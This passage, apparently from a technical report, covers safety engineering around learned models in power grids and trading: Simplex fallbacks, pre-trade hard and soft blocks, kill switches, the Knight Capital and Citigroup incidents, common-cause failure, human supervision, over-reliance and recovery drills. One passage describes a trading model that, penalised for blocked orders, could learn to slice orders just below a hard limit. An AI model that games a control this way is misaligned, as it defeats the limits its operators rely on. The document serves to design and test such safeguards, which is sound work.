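Engineers can reproduce a bad forecast from a complete log, but they can't tell from the log which input caused it. Explanation tools are meant to identify that input, usually by dividing the output among the inputs. The division is exact for a model that adds up separate effects. A forecast of 30 gigawatts might consist of 27 for an ordinary working day, 2 for the temperature and 1 for yesterday's consumption. For a neural network, a tool has to estimate the contributions, for example by changing one input at a time and measuring how the output changes.

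Such a breakdown would help engineers find the weather supplier's fault. If temperature contributes exactly 2 gigawatts three mornings in a row while the weather gets hotter, an engineer knows to check the temperature data. The National Academies committee also wants engineers to use explanation tools during validation, before deployment, to check that a model has not relied on irrelevant patterns. CISA lists longer recovery times among the consequences of models that nobody can explain.

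An explanation describes the model rather than the world, so a forecast based on outdated temperatures comes with an explanation that looks as sensible as any other. When inputs usually change together, as temperature and the month do, an explanation tool may also divide the credit between them somewhat arbitrarily, and two equally accurate models may get different explanations for the same forecast.

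CISA encourages operators to explore explanation tools where possible, but says it is an open question whether these tools, which aim to help developers understand a model, would be adequate for operational technology. That caution is reasonable, because a control-room engineer may have no training in machine learning and only half an hour to make sense of a puzzling explanation that a developer could study for a week.

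To test whether the tool helps its own engineers, an operator can insert known faults, such as a stuck sensor or a wrong calendar, into a copy of the system and time how long the engineers take to find each one with and without the tool. If the tool makes no difference, the operator would do better to spend the money on a second weather supplier. If it helps, engineers should use it to find the cause of an alarm, not as evidence that a forecast is right.

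## Limits, fallbacks and shutdown outside the model

An engineer may need hours to find the cause of an alarm, and the broker's model can send many thousands of orders in that time. Engineers therefore put a simpler mechanism around a learned component to limit what the component can do, whether or not its output is right. People must be able to check this mechanism thoroughly, because safety depends on it rather than on the model.

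### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, shows a complex subsystem that performs better but is less reliable, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and a safety check with the logic for switching between them.

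Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program that nobody has proved correct sorts a list. A short check then tests whether the items are in order and none is missing. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, a slower routine that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct even if the fast program is faulty, and only the speed of the sort depends on that program.

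Sorting is an easy case because a wrong list does no harm before the check. A physical process keeps moving while the monitor decides. Suppose a learned component controls the pump that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows at 10 metres (all figures here are assumed). Each minute:

1. the learned component, which nobody has to trust, proposes a pump speed;
2. the monitor reads the water level from its own sensor and calculates how high the water could rise if it accepted the proposal and had to stop the pump a minute later;
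3. if the water would stay below 10 metres, the monitor passes the proposal to the pump;
4. otherwise the trusted fallback, a few lines of conventional logic, takes over and stops the pump.

The water can rise by 3 centimetres a minute, and the pump takes four minutes to stop. The monitor must allow 3 centimetres for the wait until its next check, 12 for the rise while the pump stops and 5 for sensor error, so it must switch at a reading of 9.80 metres. If it switched at 9.95, the tank could overflow even if the fallback worked perfectly. Engineers use the term "recovery region" for the conditions from which the fallback can still prevent harm. For a tank, the boundary of this region is a single number, but for a system with hundreds of interacting quantities it is hard to calculate, and a cautious estimate makes the fallback take over more often than necessary.

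This calculation depends on the sensor, the monitor and the fallback, but not on how the learned component works, so engineers can retrain that component without repeating the calculation. If all the software runs on one computer, the learned component can use up the processing time and prevent the monitor from running, so the monitor needs its own hardware or a guaranteed share of the processor.

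Later versions mostly change what happens when the fallback takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan et al., 2020) puts a neural network in the untrusted role, adds a rule for returning control to it, and retrains it on situations where the fallback had to take over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) replaces only the unsafe action and lets the learned component continue. Shielding interrupts the service less, but a component that needs constant correction can stay in control for a long time unless somebody counts the corrections.

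The design suits the broker, since a program can check an order before it goes out and can nearly always block it. It suits the demand forecaster less well, because the grid operator can check only whether tomorrow's forecast is plausible. The operator has to set its firm limits on the physical grid, where equipment can measure current and voltage directly.

### Pre-trade controls

The law sets some of the monitor's rules for trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires the following checks. The settings for these checks are assumed.

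| Control | What it stops | Setting | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders at prices outside a set range, singly or over a period | 3 percent from the last price | Paying 2 percent too much |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth an unusually large amount | £50,000 | Any number of smaller orders |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for unusually many shares | 5,000 shares | Any number of smaller orders |
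| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 100 a second | 50 bad orders a second |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that has run too many times; only a designated person can restart it | 2,000 repetitions | A fault that does its damage sooner |

Value and volume limits fail in different ways, so one can catch an order that the other misses. If a data fault makes a £10 share appear to cost 10 pence, an order for 400,000 shares appears to be worth £40,000 and passes the value limit, but the volume limit stops it.

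Even together, these controls can allow a large loss. Suppose the model malfunctions and sends 50 orders a second of £20,000 each. Every order is within the limits on value, volume and messages. RTS 6 allows five seconds for a real-time alert to appear, and a trader might need another 25 to understand it and stop the model. By then the exposure could be:

50 orders a second × £20,000 × 30 seconds = £30 million

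The throttle has not triggered either, because the model has sent only 1,500 orders. If the broker overpaid by 1 percent, it has lost £300,000. A £5 million cap on the total position would take effect after five seconds and limit the loss to £50,000, even if nobody noticed the fault.

The cap must count every order as soon as the model sends it, as RTS 6 requires. If it counts only completed purchases, and confirmations arrive three seconds late, the model can send another £3 million of orders after reaching the cap.

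ESMA asks firms setting these limits to consider the full range of trading signals that a system might act on, including signals from neural networks, but nobody can list that range for a learned model. The broker should therefore base the limits on the loss it can bear, then check that they leave room for the model's normal orders. Exchanges also apply price collars and limits on order value and volume, as the FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out, but ESMA tells firms not to rely on those alone. If an order looks reasonable, an exchange cannot tell that no client requested it.

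### Hard blocks, soft blocks and slices

ESMA distinguishes between two kinds of pre-trade control. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may continue. ESMA recommends that continuing require some effort, such as re-entering the order's details.

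RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

A soft block relies on a person to reconsider the order. When a model makes 20 decisions a second, nobody can review each one, and a program that automatically confirms every warning makes the block useless. The broker could instead have the first few soft blocks alert a trader and the next one pause the model.

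ESMA also says that traders must not get around a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A learned model could do this without anyone intending it. If its training penalises blocked orders and rewards completed ones, it may learn to send many orders just below the limit.

Slicing is the execution model's normal job, so limits on single orders are not enough. Suppose the pension fund wants 100,000 shares (the parent order) and the model sends slices of up to 2,000 (the child orders). If the program fails to record completed purchases, it can send slices all day, and each one will pass a limit of 5,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects limits on the parent order, on each child order and on the running total. Before each new slice, the program should check that:

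shares bought + shares in open orders + shares in the new slice ≤ shares in the parent order

This check should run outside the model and use the exchange's confirmations, because an error in the model's own count would make the check wrong too. The parent order also needs a separate limit. If somebody types 10 million shares instead of 100,000, the slices will add up to the mistyped total and pass the check.

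### The kill switch

A firm needs a way to stop everything when a limit fails or nobody set one. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Without this information, a broker could stop a faulty model only by cancelling all its clients' orders.

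A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades. Suppose a client wants to sell £30 million of one share and buy £30 million of another, so that general market movements have little effect on the client. If the broker stops the model when it has sold £20 million and bought £5 million, the client is left with an unwanted £15 million imbalance. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for this, with alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to make sure they can shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A trader should know in advance whether to complete the purchases by hand or reverse the sales.

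### Knight Capital, August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker lost over $460 million from a 45-minute incident. Conventional software in an automated router caused the loss. The router split parent orders into child orders, much as the execution model does.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag which had once activated Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

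On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and responded with millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales.

Knight's system lacked the running-total check. Another part of the system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but nothing passed this information to the router or compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The total grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working block could have stopped the orders within the first few seconds. The block would have had to add purchases and sales together, because subtracting one from the other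 would have given a final position of only $350 million, about a twentieth of the total.

Knight had a price control, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While the faulty router was still connected to the market, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and removing it activated Power Peg there too.

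A learned component would probably not have changed the outcome. If a model had chosen the 212 orders, the router would still have repeated them. If the router had been a learned model with a wrong count, the same simple comparison would have stopped it. The investigation would have differed, because investigators could trace Knight's fault to particular lines of code and a missed server, but might never have found such a definite cause in a learned router.

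### Citigroup, May 2022

Knight had no block at the point where orders left the firm. The many blocks at Citigroup's London business stopped most of a mistaken order, but the rest was still far too large. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed that amount into the field for the number of units, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

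The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports that the system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these without having to read them.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
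| Intended sale | $0.058 billion |
| Basket that the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks in the order system | $196 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm after further blocks | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

According to the FCA, Citigroup's London desk lacked a hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. London had a limit of $2 billion for each stock, but the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion. The firm later lowered the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just below that would still add up to $87 billion, so a limit on each stock can't replace one on the whole basket.

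Another control could suspend an order if the price moved too far after the order arrived. The law firm Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* notes that Citigroup raised the threshold for this control from 5 to 15 percent during the volatile early months of the pandemic and never revisited it. A temporary change to a limit should have an expiry date, after which the old setting returns unless somebody renews the change.

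The trading algorithm's design helped limit the damage by spreading its sales over the rest of the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm sold less than 1 percent of what it had received, although other controls had also suspended many of the orders by then. Citigroup lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

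The mistake was made before the order reached the algorithm, so a learned execution model would have received the same wrong instruction, but it might have sold at a different speed. A model that had learned to finish early when prices are falling could have sold much more in 14 minutes, because its own sales would have helped push prices down and led it to sell faster. Such a model therefore needs a limit on how fast it sells as well as on how much. A learned detector of unusual orders might have flagged the $444 billion basket, but a firm doesn't need machine learning to detect an order that large.

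The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed a trade through all of them. A broker can avoid this by sending an absurd order through a complete copy of its systems, from the trader's screen to a simulated exchange, and recording which control stops the order.

### Relays, interlocks and corrected outputs

Power networks had independent protection long before they had computers. A protection relay measures the current in a line or transformer and opens a circuit breaker if the current is dangerous. Many relays react faster to larger currents. One standard setting follows the formula

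time in seconds = 0.14 / ((measured current / set current)^0.02 − 1)

At twice the set current, this relay waits 10 seconds, which gives a brief overload time to pass. At ten times the set current, as in a short circuit, it waits 3 seconds. Engineers usually multiply these times by a fraction to make the relay faster. The relay works without a forecast, and a wrong output from a model elsewhere doesn't affect it, as long as the relay has its own sensor and the model cannot change its settings.

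An interlock prevents a dangerous combination of actions. For example, it may stop a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed, or stop anyone from connecting a live power line to earth. Unlike a relay, which reacts after a measurement goes out of range, an interlock blocks the command in advance, whether it comes from a person or a program.

Software can also limit a model's output before it reaches the equipment. Myllyaho and colleagues mention an electric vehicle whose software capped speed and steering angle regardless of what the learned controller requested. A power schedule is more complicated because its parts have to fit together. Suppose a neural network proposes outputs of 12, 10 and 7.4 gigawatts for three groups of power stations. The total is 29.4, but the forecast is 30. A conventional program can look for the closest schedule that meets the known constraints:

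minimise Σ (corrected output − proposed output)²

subject to: total output = 30, and each group stays within its limits

If the first group is already at its maximum of 12, the program adds 0.3 gigawatts to each of the others, which gives 12, 10.3 and 7.7.

The corrected schedule satisfies only the constraints written into the program. If these omit the limits of the power lines, the correction itself could overload a line. The program also takes the total from the demand forecast, so if actual demand will be 33 gigawatts rather than the forecast amount, it adjusts the schedule to the wrong total. Operators should record the size of each correction, since a model whose outputs suddenly need much larger corrections has probably left its operating range. If no schedule meets all the constraints, the system needs a fallback.

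### Returning to conventional automation

CISA asks operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. It also asks them to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their incident procedures.

A single threshold can cause repeated switching between a model and its fallback. Suppose the grid operator replaces the model's forecast with the fallback rule's whenever the two differ by more than 2 gigawatts. If the difference stays close to 2 gigawatts, the control room could use one forecast at nine o'clock and the other at ten, and different power stations would prepare to start each time. Separate conditions for leaving the model and returning to it are better. The operator might switch to the fallback when the difference exceeds 2 gigawatts, and return to the model only after the difference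 has stayed below 1 gigawatt for three days and an engineer has approved the change.

Handing control to the fallback can also cause a disturbance. If a learned controller runs a water pump at 80 percent of full speed, and the fallback starts from a stored setting of 40 percent, the sudden drop in speed may send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes. The fallback should start from the current speed and move gradually to its own setting, unless the reason for the switch requires an immediate stop.

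### When switching off is dangerous

Disconnecting part of a grid shifts its load to the rest. Suppose three identical lines carry 400 megawatts each, and each can safely carry 550. If a faulty monitor raises a false alarm and disconnects one line, the other two have to carry 600 each. Their relays then disconnect them as well, and the city they supply loses power.

Something similar contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003. A relay disconnected a heavily loaded line in Ohio that had no short circuit. The relay worked according to its settings, but the line's high current and low voltage together gave the same reading as a distant fault. The official US–Canadian investigation identified the loss of that line as the start of the uncontrollable cascade, which left about 50 million people without electricity.

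The engineer has to decide what "off" means for each component and situation. A machine that cuts metal can stop. A controller that regulates voltage might hold its last setting for a few minutes, but not through an evening when demand rises by a third. A cooling pump in a power station may have to keep running even when its controller is suspect, because the equipment it cools stays hot after shutdown. CISA notes that every sector has its own safe states and procedures, so no general rule can identify them.

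Switching a component off is safest when the rest of the system has room to absorb the change. If the three lines were at 250 megawatts each, losing one would be harmless. An automatic shutdown rule should therefore check the state of the grid as well as that of the model, although this makes the rule more complicated and harder to prove correct.

### Can several models check one another?

Instead of a simple fallback, the control room could run three models and use the middle forecast. That forecast is far too low only if at least two of the three are.

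Suppose each of three models gives an estimate that is far too low on 1 day in 100. If the models err independently, two or more will be far too low together on about 3 × 0.01² of days, or roughly 1 in 3,400. If some errors have a cause that affects all three models at once, this will happen much more often.

| Share of each model's large errors with a common cause | Days on which the middle forecast is far too low |
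|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,400 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 810 |
| 30 percent | 1 in 320 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure. It affects hardware too, for example when one flood disables three pumps in the same basement.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption for conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the others were each right in more than 99 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed on the same input, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

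The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Supporters of the method objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed many of the shared faults. In a follow-up analysis of the same programs, groups of three that took a majority vote still failed on average about 19 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundred times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the safety of the system.

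Learned models have more reasons to fail together, because they often share training data as well as a task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Demand forecasters are very different from language models, so the 60 percent figure doesn't apply to them, but forecasters trained on the same records might well fail together because of that shared data.

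Myllyaho and colleagues excluded voting among identical copies of a model from the designs they studied because they could not see what it would add. A copy can take over when a server breaks, but it gives the same wrong output for the same input. They also warn that a different backup model may share the first one's defects. A backup is more likely to make different errors if it uses a separate data supplier, is trained on records from another region, or is based on physical laws than if it only has a new random seed.

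Money spent on a second complex model might do more good elsewhere. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo writes that dividing development resources among several versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on its design. Sha puts more weight on a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running. Combining several forecasting models is a good way to reduce everyday error, as it did for the French utility during the lockdown, but the grid operator shouldn't reduce its reserves just because three models agree.

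### Losses inside every limit

External limits are good at stopping absurd outputs but nearly useless against slightly wrong ones. Suppose the broker's model handles 200 client orders a day, worth €1 million each, and starts to overpay by 0.02 percent. This costs €40,000 a day. On the sixth day the total passes €200,000, the most the broker would accept from a single incident, and after a year it is about €10 million. The limits don't catch the error because every price is well inside the collar, the share counts are right and the model never trades too fast.

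A daily loss limit can't reliably catch a loss of €40,000 a day. If the cost of an order varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about €71,000. A limit of €40,000 would therefore stop a healthy model on more than one day in four. A limit that rarely stopped a healthy model would have to be several times higher, and the faulty model's daily loss would seldom trigger it. The loss is detectable only in the average over many orders. Detecting it with reasonable confidence takes about 19 trading days, by which time it has reached some €760,000. The broker can reduce that sum by giving the model fewer orders, but not by tightening its limits.

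The grid operator has the same problem with a single output. Its software might reject any forecast that is below 15 gigawatts, above 45 gigawatts, or more than 2 gigawatts from the fallback rule's forecast. On the hot public holiday, the forecaster predicts 30 gigawatts and the fallback rule predicts 30.5, but demand reaches 33. Because the forecast passes every check, the only remaining protections are the reserves and the possibility that an engineer in the control room doubts the forecast early enough to start another power station.

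## Human supervision and recovery

An engineer who doubts tomorrow's forecast at ten in the morning can still have another power station ready for tomorrow evening. A trader who doubts the broker's model may have only a few seconds. A person can prevent serious harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm

A malfunctioning execution model can reach the broker's €200,000 loss limit in 5 to 20 seconds. A trader needs about 30 seconds to see the alert, understand it and stop the model, so the stop has to be automatic.

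Approving every slice in advance is also impractical. The model makes 20 decisions a second, or 612,000 in a trading day, and the broker would need 200 traders to check them at ten seconds each. One trader could approve the client orders instead, because the model handles only 200 a day and checking them at two minutes each takes less than seven hours.

The grid operator's forecasting system informs one important decision a day. Suppose the next day's forecast arrives at 10:00, and the control room must notify power stations that need a day's notice by noon. The control room then has two hours to act, which is enough if it is well prepared.

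*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for the human roles. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person *over* the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results.

| Decision or failure | Time until serious harm | Time a person needs | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
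| Client order reaches the broker | None until trading starts | 2 minutes | Trader approves it (in the loop) |
| Model sends a slice | 50 milliseconds to decide | 10 seconds | Automatic check |
| Model buys out of control | 5 to 20 seconds | 30 seconds | Automatic stop, then a trader takes over |
| Model overpays by 0.02 percent | 5 trading days | About 19 trading days to detect | Analyst reviews averages (over the loop), too late to stay within the loss limit |
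| Next day's forecast is too low | 2 hours until the notice deadline | 90 minutes | Engineer approves it (in the loop) |
| Demand rises above the forecast during the day | Several hours, with reserves | 90 minutes | Engineer watches and intervenes (on the loop) |
| Short circuit on a power line | A few seconds at most | Longer than that | Protection relay |

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, that manual shutdown works if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

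Some control rooms already use AI for decisions that a person can approve. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that suggests several plans for preventing overloaded power lines over the next 24 hours. Operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves.

### Two official positions

CISA advises infrastructure operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) says that having a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic".

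These statements conflict less than they seem to. CISA is writing about equipment that can injure people, and it says "limit" rather than "forbid". Breeden is talking about software agents that trade or make payments. She rejects only the rule that humans must approve every action, and she wants more sophisticated governance in its place. Neither position would require a trader to approve each of 612,000 slices or allow a model to disconnect a city without human approval.

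CISA and Breeden differ on what should happen when a person cannot keep up with the AI. CISA advises restricting the AI, while Breeden expects the AI to go ahead and the controls around it to change. The difference makes sense, since a broker can usually stop safely and a grid operator often can't. The hard cases are fast processes in infrastructure, such as a learned controller that adjusts voltage every second. CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. In practice, the person then approves the thresholds rather than the adjustments, which is close to Breeden's position.

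Breeden's remark does not justify a broker dropping human approval where there is time for it. A trader can still check each client order.

### Why people stop checking

People who have enough time may still not use it well. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as trusting an AI's advice when one would make a better decision alone.

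Bainbridge explained why supervisors of automatic systems are prone to this. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Skills and knowledge fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be inexperienced. Operators also need a sense of what the process is currently doing, and those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An engineer who suddenly has to take over starts without that sense, and getting it could take a third of the 90 minutes available.

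A more accurate forecaster gives operators less practice at handling its errors. If it makes one large error a year and five crews share the work, each crew sees one about every five years. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These figures don't apply to a control room, where the advice is wrong far less often and staff can compare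 it with last week's demand. But they suggest that hiring experienced people reduces the errors caused by wrong advice and doesn't eliminate them.

Giving people more information about automated advice may not stop them from following it when it is wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose between two manoeuvres with the help of an automated aid. They followed its advice in 75.3 percent of trials when it was right and 56.6 percent when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors. Participants with a more transparent version of the aid followed wrong advice more often than those with the less transparent version (60.6 against 51.3 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

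The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. Awareness seems a weaker remedy than practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator training where that is impossible. An engineer who uses a forecasting model could write down an estimate of tomorrow's peak before seeing the model's. This takes time, and Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Writing down an estimate once or twice a week may be a reasonable compromise.

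### Too many alarms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested what helps control-room operators handle faults. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 of them. One group had no special support. A second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI that detected faults early and recommended steps. Each participant faced two fairly simple faults and one that set off a flood of alarms.

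In the simple cases, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with everything except AI. In the alarm flood, the AI did not significantly improve the outcome, but when the alarms were filtered, significantly fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm.

The groups had 21 to 23 people each. With 21 per group, a test at the usual 5 percent level would miss a fall in failures from 60 to 30 percent about half the time, so the AI may have helped in ways the experiment could not detect. None of the scenarios involved wrong advice from the AI, so the study doesn't measure over-reliance. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that AI support lowered perceived workload among 47 participants on a similar simulator, but people can also feel less burdened because they have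 stopped checking the AI's advice.

Two trading incidents at Citigroup's London business, both involving conventional software, show the same problem. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price in May 2018. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the alert for the buy order and resubmitted part of that order, but they didn't see the alert for the sell order until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring system had not ranked its alerts by value or urgency.

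In the $444 billion mistake of May 2022, one team failed to react to 284 alerts. Another team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, so its staff saw only a small part of the problem. According to the FCA, they emailed about it 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later. A filter should therefore combine related alarms and show their total value instead of hiding most of them.

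### Switching off and carrying on

Any trader or control-room engineer on shift who sees an alarm should be able to switch the model off without asking permission, and without blame if the alarm turns out to be false. Switching the model back on should require two people, one of them from outside the team that built it. These rules will probably cause some unnecessary stops, which is acceptable as long as the fallback works.

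CISA tells operators to maintain a "known good state", so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. For conventional software, this state is usually an earlier version with its settings. For a learned component, it must also include the parameters, the input data and the thresholds of its monitors. Saved copies must go back further than a fault can stay hidden. If a forecasting model updates itself every night, and a bad sensor raises its average error from 2 to 2.5 percent, the operator may need 56 days to notice. A backup system that keeps only 30 days of copies will by then contain only damaged models.

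An earlier model may also be no better than the current one. Restoring February's forecasting model would not have helped in the lockdown of April 2020, because people's behaviour had changed. After a cyberattack, the operator can't trust the computers either. Breeden asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild core systems on bare machines.

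The broker has to restore its records before its model, because staff cannot know what remains to be bought until they compare the exchange's list of completed and open orders with the firm's own. If traders can handle only 30 client orders a day by hand, they should start with half-finished hedges, then take orders due that day, and tell the other clients that their orders will be delayed.

The grid operator switches to the fallback rule and holds more reserve. If the rule's errors have twice the standard deviation of the model's, and both follow a normal distribution, the operator needs a margin of 4 gigawatts with the rule to get the same protection as 2 gigawatts with the model. The operator pays for the extra 2 gigawatts each day it runs without the model.

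### Finding a cause without a faulty line

Investigators can't search a neural network for the wrong instruction, but they can replace one part of the system at a time and see when the bad output disappears. After a bad forecast, they:

1. rerun the logged model on the logged inputs, and suspect the surrounding software or hardware if the result differs from the original forecast;
2. rerun it with corrected inputs, and suspect the data supply if the forecast becomes good;
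3. run the previous version of the model on the same inputs, and suspect the latest update if the old version does better;
4. look for similar days in the training records, and suspect a gap in coverage if there are few, or a concept shift if there are many and demand was different on them.

The stale temperatures from the weather supplier would show up at step 2, and the hot public holiday at step 4.

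Sometimes investigators will find no fault, because even a healthy model occasionally makes a large error. If it makes one a year on average, the chance of another within 30 days of the first is about 8 percent, and the chance of two or more further errors is 0.3 percent. Three in a month are therefore strong evidence of a fault. These figures assume that errors are independent, so investigators should count several large errors during the same heatwave as one event.

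### What to show before a restart

The operator can't wait three years for statistical proof that large errors are rare enough. Two weeks of parallel running can reveal a clear rise in the average error, but it provides almost no evidence about rare errors.

A restart therefore has to depend mainly on what the investigation found. The operator should show that:

- the repaired system handles the inputs that caused the failure, and variations on them;
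- it still passes the tests that it passed before the failure;
- a monitor would now detect the same fault in time;
- the fallback is ready in case the repair doesn't work.

If nobody found a cause, the model should return to service only with less authority. The grid operator could exclude similar days from the model's operating range and keep some of the extra reserve. The broker could start with small orders and a lower cap on the total position, then raise both in steps.

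### How quickly service must return

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan how they will recover their computer systems and to test those plans at least once a year. Each firm decides how long each function may be unavailable and how much recent data it may lose, taking into account how critical the function is. After an incident, the firm must also check and reconcile its data. UK rules focus instead on the services customers receive. Banks, exchanges, the largest investment firms and some others must set an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service, and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios.

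| Rule | What must return | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Each function of a financial firm | The firm sets it |
| UK impact tolerances | Each important business service | The firm sets it |
| NERC standard EOP-008 (North America) | Control-centre functions, after loss of the main centre | 2 hours |
| NERC standard BAL-002 | Balance between supply and demand, after sudden loss of a large power station | Usually 15 minutes |
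| EU emergency and restoration code | Control-room functions, at a backup site | 3 hours |
| Great Britain's restoration standard, from the end of 2026 | Supply after a national blackout | 60 percent of demand in every region in 24 hours, all of it in 5 days |

The UK approach suits the broker's model. If traders can complete urgent orders by hand, the service stays within its tolerance even if the model is off for a month. Under either approach, a silent failure is harder to handle than an outage. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and a model that has slowly gone out of date hardly fits that definition. A firm should measure its recovery time from the first wrong output, because its clients start losing money then, before anyone notices the failure.

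None of the grid rules in the table sets a deadline for replacing a demand forecast, so the operator has to work back from the last time a better forecast would still be useful, which here is noon.

### A drill for losing the forecaster

Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", which test whether people recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. The drill below combines a reliance drill with a test of the fallback. It takes place on a training copy of the control-room system, with an off-duty crew. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate of a live system, because operators would stop trusting it. The times in the drill are assumed.

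| Time | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 09:40 | Organisers load a forecast of 30 gigawatts for tomorrow's peak, based on last week's temperatures. The true figure in the scenario is 33. |
| 10:00 | The crew receives the forecast, and the clock starts. |
| By 10:30 | Someone questions the forecast and gives a reason. |
| By 10:35 | The shift engineer switches the forecaster off and records the time. |
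| By 10:50 | The fallback rule produces a forecast from another supplier's weather data. |
| By 11:10 | A second engineer compares it with last week's demand and corrects obvious errors. |
| By 11:30 | The crew adopts it, adds 2 gigawatts of reserve and drafts notices to the slow-starting power stations. |
| By 14:00 | The modelling team reproduces the bad forecast from the log and finds the old temperatures. |

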